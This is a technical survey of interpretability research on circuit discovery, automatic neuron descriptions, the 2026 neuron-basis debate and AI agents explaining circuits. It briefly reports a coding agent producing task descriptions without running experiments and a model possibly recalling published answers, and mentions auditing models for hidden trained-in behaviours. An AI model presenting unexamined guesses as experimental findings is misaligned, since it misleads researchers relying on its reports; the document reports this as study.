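Faithfulness scores, which are meant to show that a circuit is real, depend on what researchers put in place of the removed activations. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits with known ones on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the Mary and John task, ACDC scored 0.87 with activations from corrupted prompts but 0.54 with zeros. In a tiny transformer that the researchers had compiled from a program for reversing lists, it scored 0.20 with corrupted activations but 1.00 with zeros. The scores also depended on the output measure. On the task with years, ACDC scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The run that found 68 correct edges used the second measure, so it was a good result from a setting that did badly overall.

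The usual reply is that setting activations to zero pushes a model into states it never reaches on real text, so researchers should use activations from matched prompts instead. Mueller and colleagues go further and treat the corrupted prompt as part of the task definition. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the search finds how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from preferring Mary to John. MIB fixes the prompt pairs so that methods can be compared. An auditor would still have to decide which comparison matters, and a harmful behaviour may have no obvious harmless counterpart.

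Even with the test fixed, the more faithful circuit may not be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined 1,680 outputs from four search methods on fourteen tasks. Among circuits of the same size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes performed worse on new prompts.

The choice of summary measure can also reverse a result. On MIB's tasks, Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner on CPR, largely because Matryoshka's circuits outperformed the full model. CMD penalises that. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues added up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka attribution 1.0. They recommend reporting several measures, which is sensible but leaves researchers without a single measure of whether a circuit is right.

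### Many circuits and no exact search

Several circuits can pass the same test, partly because of backup heads, which also distort the scores of individual parts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored groups of heads in GPT-2 small by patching each group alone, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. The order reversed when they held later heads at their normal values, with the main heads scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

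*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how even replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuit EAP-IG found. It proposes circuits with guaranteed stability. These would make results repeatable, but the results could still be wrong if the method makes the same mistake every time.

Researchers cannot check every possible circuit. Each edge can be either included or left out, so GPT-2 small has 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. An efficient exact method is unlikely to exist for the general problem, because *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) cites a result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding the smallest adequate circuit is computationally intractable. ACDC avoids an exhaustive search by testing each edge once and never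 reconsidering a removal, so it may miss a smaller or better circuit.

Finding circuits is intractable in the worst case, but it may be easier in trained networks. Sun scores each edge by importance instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. These scores make circuits easier to compute and compare, but they don't determine where a circuit ends. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits with provable guarantees, arguing that most existing algorithms offer none and that small changes to the input can make a circuit unfaithful.

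### One task at a time

Each search explains one behaviour on one set of prompts. Someone must first suspect the behaviour, then write matching pairs of original and corrupted prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) identifies the need for these pairs as the practical bottleneck that has limited most searches to a few standard tasks.

Even a search on simple addition may cover only part of the task. Sun divided addition in Gemma-2 2B into 64 kinds of problem, by how many digits each number had, and scored the edges for each kind. The results fell into roughly five families. The model used noticeably different edges when the longer number came first than when it came second, and in some cases switching the order changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

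*MechRL* (2026) points out another inefficiency, which is that finding one circuit does not speed up the search for the next. It trains a search program on twelve behaviours, and the program can then find circuits for new ones without a fresh search. This could help if researchers had a very large number of behaviours to study, but computing time is probably not the main limit. At 15 minutes per search, a thousand parallel searches would complete two million tasks in about three weeks. Searches in a 100-billion-parameter model would take longer, but researchers would find it much harder to write two million sets of prompts and know that they had covered everything important.

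They would also have two million lists of parts to explain. A search can show that an edge connects a head to an MLP, but not what information passes along it or what the MLP does with that information. Conmy and colleagues leave explaining this to the researcher, and others have since given the task to AI agents. The parts can also be large. Each MLP in GPT-2 small is a single node in the graph but contains about 4.7 million parameters, more than 90 times as many as the whole curve circuit.

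## Automatic descriptions of neurons, from GPT-2 to Qwen3.6

An automatic search can show that an MLP matters, but it doesn't explain what the thousands of neurons inside it do. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these neurons, and larger models have hundreds of thousands or millions. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had earlier helped analyze the curve circuit by hand.

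### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, divide the method into three steps:

1. Explain: the researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 sees these with the activation on each token, and writes a phrase such as "days of the week".
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the phrase and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
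3. Score: the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0.

Suppose that a neuron responds to dates and times. The table compares its real activations on five tokens with predictions from two possible descriptions.

| | We | met | on | Tuesday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
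| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If *a* is the real activation, *s* is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

For "days of the week" this gives 60 / √(62 × 80) ≈ 0.85, and for "days and times of day" it gives 70 / √(62 × 80) ≈ 0.99. The first description scores well even though it misses the neuron's second-strongest response, because the strongest token dominates the calculation.

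A more direct test puts the predicted activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measures how much the output changes. The researchers compare this with the change from setting the neuron to its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations ÷ change with average activation)

This is expensive to compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

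Most of the scores were low. According to OpenAI's accompanying summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The team then looked for directions that would be easier to describe than single neurons, by repeatedly writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. This raised the average score in layer 10 from 0.147 to 0.718.

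Larger models wrote somewhat better descriptions, although even GPT-4's were worse than people's. But scores fell steeply as the model being described got larger. Olah had hoped that automation would keep pace because it improves along with AI, but larger models also seemed harder to describe.

The descriptions also cover only what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same description would fit both.

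### High scores for wrong descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the descriptions of 300 neurons, out of roughly 1,700 that by their count scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they asked GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, for 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, then put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these passages fitted the description.

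On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not help identify the accurate descriptions, perhaps partly because all 300 scores were so close together.

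The cause is the choice of text for scoring. GPT-4 was scored on ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the years it names. But it correctly predicts the five strong excerpts, so the mistake can only show up if "2001" appears in one of the random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

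1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The wrong description would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affect what the model does. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most of their tasks, which included verb tenses and capital cities, replacing the activations of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as doing so for random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, which shows that the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks but the descriptions poorly identified them.

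### Features by the million

By this time many researchers had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which they expected to be easier to describe. There are far too many features to label by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a system to describe them automatically and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they gave a larger Llama model 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active and had it write a description. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

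Simulation, which predicts an activation for every token, is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tests. In detection, a model reads the description and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark certain tokens and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Detection costs $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Even so, checking a million descriptions would cost nearly 30 times as much as writing them.

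Fuzzing correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.69) than simulation did (0.60). These tests also include passages where the feature is inactive, so they can catch descriptions that are too broad. They would still miss the error about 2001 if none of those passages contained that year. Paulo and colleagues say the selection of inactive passages needs work.

The quality of the descriptions also depends on which excerpts the describing model is shown. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations, as in the GPT-2 XL study, were concise but often failed on weaker ones. Using excerpts from the full range of activations covered more cases but sometimes made the descriptions too broad to be useful. A better describing model made little difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored about the same as Llama's, and both were similar to a person's.

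Features scored much higher than neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, which made the neurons as selective as features usually are. At the time, this looked like good evidence for studying features instead of neurons.

### Good scores without any learning

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the method on untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on these networks and had a Llama model describe 100 features from each.

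The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random version scored lower in the smallest, so the test became less informative as the models grew. But the trained model's scores fell close to chance when the researchers fed it a new random vector in place of each token's usual one.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. A feature that fires only on the word "bank" is easy to describe accurately, but even an untrained network can have one. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as features became more abstract, while in random models it stayed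 low. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare results like this to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

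### Cammarata's case against superposition

Interest in neurons revived in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the evidence that led it to turn away from neurons.

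Part of the argument is about the original example of superposition, the InceptionV1 car feature that seems to spread over dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought later layers recovered the car from that combination of neurons. Cammarata now says nothing in the network uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Cammarata helped discover the example and has good reason to know its weaknesses, so this reversal seriously weakens the example.

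This does not show that networks never use superposition. Bricken and colleagues also had another reason to expect it, because an earlier paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had shown that superposition can arise in training when useful features are rare in the data. Gorton's work on InceptionV1's double-curve neurons is also hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view, because it is not obvious why a neuron's response to one angle would have grown out of its response to another.

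The argument also draws on an experiment with InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made it hard for the later layers to learn. After retraining the network with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In further versions spanning a 300-fold range in size, a single neuron in a smaller network might cover many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the small networks should instead have combined unrelated things.

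This is hard to reconcile with the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people found the newest image models slightly less interpretable than InceptionV1. Those tests measured how well people could predict a unit's response, whereas Cammarata judges whether a neuron makes sense. The two standards could give different results, but Cammarata's leaves more room for the judge's expectations to affect the result.

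Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step has an obvious reason, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, a neuron would have several meanings because they seldom interfere with each other, and knowing one would reveal almost nothing about the others.

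The distinction matters because, if Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. This helps less if an auditor is looking for surprises, because few people who know that a neuron detects "iy" would expect "do it yourself".

Superposition could also be common in a network whose neurons are all easy to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats the two as separate questions. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With 112 neurons per dimension, the directions they write in must overlap, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

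### Counting neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It counts "neuron poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in GPT-2 can be strongly positive but barely negative. In Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input vector, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that lets positive values through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. The second number, u·x, can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. These two signs, called poles, push the residual stream in opposite directions.

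Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These figures depend on how many weak activations the researcher counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata treats these weak responses as extensions of the neuron's main function, but a stricter judge might count them separately. Looking only at strong activations in some small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

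Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the share with one job look higher. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in 0.9² = 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons could still have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

### Testing the neurons of Qwen3.6

In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

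They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so someone explaining a neuron can concentrate on when it fires strongly. The result doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the strongest ones are different on every token.

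For each neuron's strong activations, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier components made the neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by cause and effect differs from the standard researchers applied in 2023, since two passages on unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

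AI agents wrote the descriptions, running experiments on each neuron instead of reading a fixed set of excerpts. The researchers tested the descriptions in three main ways:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation: replace the neuron's strong activations with predicted ones | The neuron removed, and a ceiling on how much of the damage could be restored | 73% of the restorable damage undone |
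| Synthesis: write text that makes the neuron fire | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens | Stronger than anything in those tokens |

Detection is the easiest of these. A neuron for Colorado will seldom fire in random text, so even a vague description such as "American places" might do well. The 95% could also mislead an auditor who used the descriptions to search for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fired. The judge would flag about 50 passages by mistake for each real one, so only about 2% of the passages it flagged would be correct.

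The simulation test is more demanding, and resembles the ablation score that required too much computation to use widely in 2023. A description restores the model's performance only if it predicts the neuron's activations well enough for later layers to use them. The test covers only strong activations, so it provides less evidence about the rest of what the neuron does. The synthesis test is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neuron, although other things may drive it too. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

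### What neurons add to the output

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program that supports Goodfire with a different kind of evidence. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. If that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

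One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward the name "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. Someone reading the text that activates the neuron might call it polysemantic, but it affects the output the same way in both cases. Neurons like this would explain some of the poor descriptions from earlier years, which covered only what made neurons fire.

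Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they usually had to alter many neurons to corrupt a model's knowledge of a single fact. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret them, but an explanation of the model's knowledge of that fact has to cover them all.

Neurons may already be useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into models.

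### Larger models use more neurons

All of Goodfire's figures on sparsity come from one model. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (ones without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

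| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the models did, which is mildly encouraging for scaling. But to explain everything that matters for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model, a researcher would still have to account for 286,000 neurons and how they work together.

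Describing every neuron in that model looks more manageable. If 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, the model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. This is close to the two million circuits that a 100-billion-parameter model might contain, but each pole needs only a short description. At Paulo and colleagues' price, 2.7 million descriptions would cost about $540, although descriptions from agents that run experiments would presumably cost much more. The descriptions would not cover the attention heads or the connections between components.

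inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure leaves something out. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its neurons. Including it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss. That is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

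Neurons may also look more selective than they are because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

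These results don't refute Cammarata, despite the post's title. The test measures how many neurons are in use, not what any of them means, so a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each one had a single clear function.

### Which text the researchers examine

A description can only cover the text that someone has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to Goodfire's results. Interpretability was meant to anticipate how a model might behave in unfamiliar situations, so it matters whether the descriptions hold on unfamiliar text. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better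 than reading the prompt does.

Paulo and colleagues had already found that the choice of text can greatly affect how many features a researcher can describe. In one large set of Gemma features, 15% never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so a researcher using that sample could not have described them. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

The synthesis test by Tigges and colleagues partly addresses the objection, since the agents wrote new text and the neurons responded as expected. But the agents wrote that text to fit the description, so they had no reason to write the kind of text in which a hidden exception would appear.

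### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata contrasts the 90% for Qwen3-32B with the GPT-2 XL project of 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures differ in almost every respect:

| | Bills and colleagues | Cammarata |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| What they counted | Neurons | Neuron poles |
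| Standard | Predicted activations closely match real ones | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 90% |

The change of standard probably explains a large part of the gap. The 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 make up 0.55% of GPT-2 XL, so the 1.7% must come from a looser cut-off. It was probably near 0.7, because Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. Even that cut-off is strict. The directions that the OpenAI team had adjusted to be easy to describe averaged only 0.718, so many of them would presumably have fallen below it. A neuron with one clear function would pass Cammarata's standard, but it can still get a low score if GPT-4 misunderstood the function or mispredicted how strongly the neuron activates.

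Better tools must account for some of the rest. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and it saw only the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly. Newer agents can test their guesses and examine how a neuron affects the output, which can matter a lot. For example, Cammarata describes an automatic tool that looked only at the preceding text and found several "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. A stronger language model is probably not enough without such changes in method, since Paulo and colleagues gained little by switching to one.

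The contribution of the models themselves is the hardest to judge. The retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture can make a large difference, and OpenAI found in 2023 that changing a language model's activation function raised its scores. Bricken and colleagues had people rate neurons in a one-layer transformer, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Weak automatic tools cannot explain that score, since people gave the ratings, although they may have been looking at the wrong thing. But in the GPT-2 work, larger models scored worse. The neurons that Paulo and colleagues tested in 2024 came from modern models and still scored far below autoencoder features. If newer models were the main reason for the change, those neurons should have looked much clearer.

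Researchers could separate these causes by swapping the methods between models. Applying Cammarata's standard and tools to GPT-2 XL would show how many of its neurons were already readable, and applying the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B would show how much the models have changed. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

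## AI agents that explain circuits

A search can list the heads and MLPs in a circuit without explaining what they do, and a description of a neuron covers only that neuron. To explain a circuit, a researcher forms a hypothesis about a component, chooses an experiment that could refute it, and uses the result to revise the hypothesis. Some researchers now use AI agents for this whole process. These agents are language models that can run code and decide what to do next.

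In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues built an early example, MAIA, to study vision models. *AnyBottle* (2026), which reuses MAIA, includes a version of MAIA's instructions. The agent can look at the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure how the neuron responds. If it were studying InceptionV1's curve neuron 3b:379, for which these photographs often contain clocks, it could generate a square clock, see the response drop, and try curves instead.

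How well these agents work depends heavily on the underlying model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o and had to repeat the run for about 30 neurons that got no description the first time. Three open models could not run MAIA properly, partly because they did not write working code.

### Circuits with a known answer

A circuit has several parts that work together, and usually nobody knows the correct explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 84 small transformers whose algorithms were already known. Each began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting, which a compiler turned into a transformer. Earlier researchers then retrained the transformer so that its weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. The circuits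 have 163 components in total, about two each.

The agent, called HyVE, receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must write a sentence about what each component does, describe the task of the whole circuit, and give each component one of five roles:

| Role | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
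| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

One of the transformers calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Given "c x a", it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, began with the MLP in the first layer. It observed that the MLP's outputs for other letters were all similar, but its output for "x" was very different, and guessed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it patched the output for "x" into the position of another letter, and vice versa. Both patches had almost exactly the predicted effect, and the guess was right.

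HyVE did less well on the attention head that calculates the fraction. Its explanation was that the head attends mainly to positions containing "x". In fact the head attends equally to every position and averages the MLP's signals. A head that attended only to "x" would output a fraction of 1 however many other letters there were. HyVE proposed replacing the head's output with its average and checking whether the answers got worse. This test can show that the head is necessary, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

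Khan and colleagues checked the roles against the known answers. Two language models graded the written descriptions, and only the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with those of two human judges on a sample of 17 components. The scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
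| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task description | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every aggregator and router is an attention head, and all the other components are MLPs. Labeling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would be right 104 times out of 163, a score of 0.64. The component descriptions are a better test, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

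In the sample of 17 components, the three stronger models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. They nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

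An agent can also get a good score without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Readers could not tell from the task descriptions alone which ones were based on experiments.

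Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions in the benchmark, got seven wrong. It often described a component as important because its output pointed towards the right answer. This is a mistake for the last MLP, for example. Its output strongly favours the right answer, but removing it only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%.

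The loop worked best on one of the attention heads. Claude first proposed that this head was the main one carrying the third number, but removing it changed nothing. Claude then guessed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two others that do the same job. Accuracy fell much further than when only those two were removed.

### One head in the Mary and John circuit

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave agents six circuits that people had already explained in ordinary language models. One was the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 18 heads when the eight backup heads are excluded, as they were here.

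A separate run of the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studies each head. It starts with 20 example sentences and results showing where the head attends and which words its output favours. In each round it interprets the latest results, lists several hypotheses, and designs new experiments, which can include patching and sentences it writes itself. Across the six circuits, runs averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. Claude then uses the finished descriptions to group heads with similar functions, without running more experiments.

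One run studied head 9 in layer 9, which Wang and colleagues call a name mover. In the first results, when Gregory was giving something to Joseph, the head put 81% of its attention on "Joseph" and strongly favoured that name as the next word. The agent listed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, anyone who isn't acting, or the first name in the sentence. To distinguish between them, the agent replaced giving with talking and listening, swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It also tried companies instead of people.

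The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not performing the action and promotes that person's name, but that it does not do this for companies. Patching the head lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent's conclusion is close to the published account but adds the point about companies.

But the agent also concluded that the head carries information about position rather than about which name it is. That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the head's output picks out the right name with a probability near 1. It also credited the head with identifying who is acting, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the S-inhibition heads. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily credit it with a calculation that happened earlier.

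### Agreement with published accounts

Haklay and colleagues compared the agents with people by having GPT-5 match each description to the closest one in the original paper. The agents did fairly well but seldom matched the human account completely. A simpler system, in which Claude read one fixed batch of results and answered immediately, did about as well. Either the agents' extra experiments added little, or the comparison could not detect what they added.

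Scoring an agent's explanation against a human one may be unreliable because the human explanation may be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that described this head accurately could receive a lower score for disagreeing with the human explanation.

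Claude may also have seen the published answer in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it correctly listed the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number. The agents had not mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terminology, so the researchers could easily have missed that Claude already knew the circuit. For another circuit, Claude did not recall the paper but still guessed roughly the right algorithm from a single example sentence.

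To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's answers got much worse once α passed 0.7, so it was using the data and not only reciting from memory. Below 0.7 the answers hardly changed, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

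Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two heads. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

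A score near 1 means that the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score suggests that it belongs in another. The averages for each circuit were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agents | Single-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
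| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

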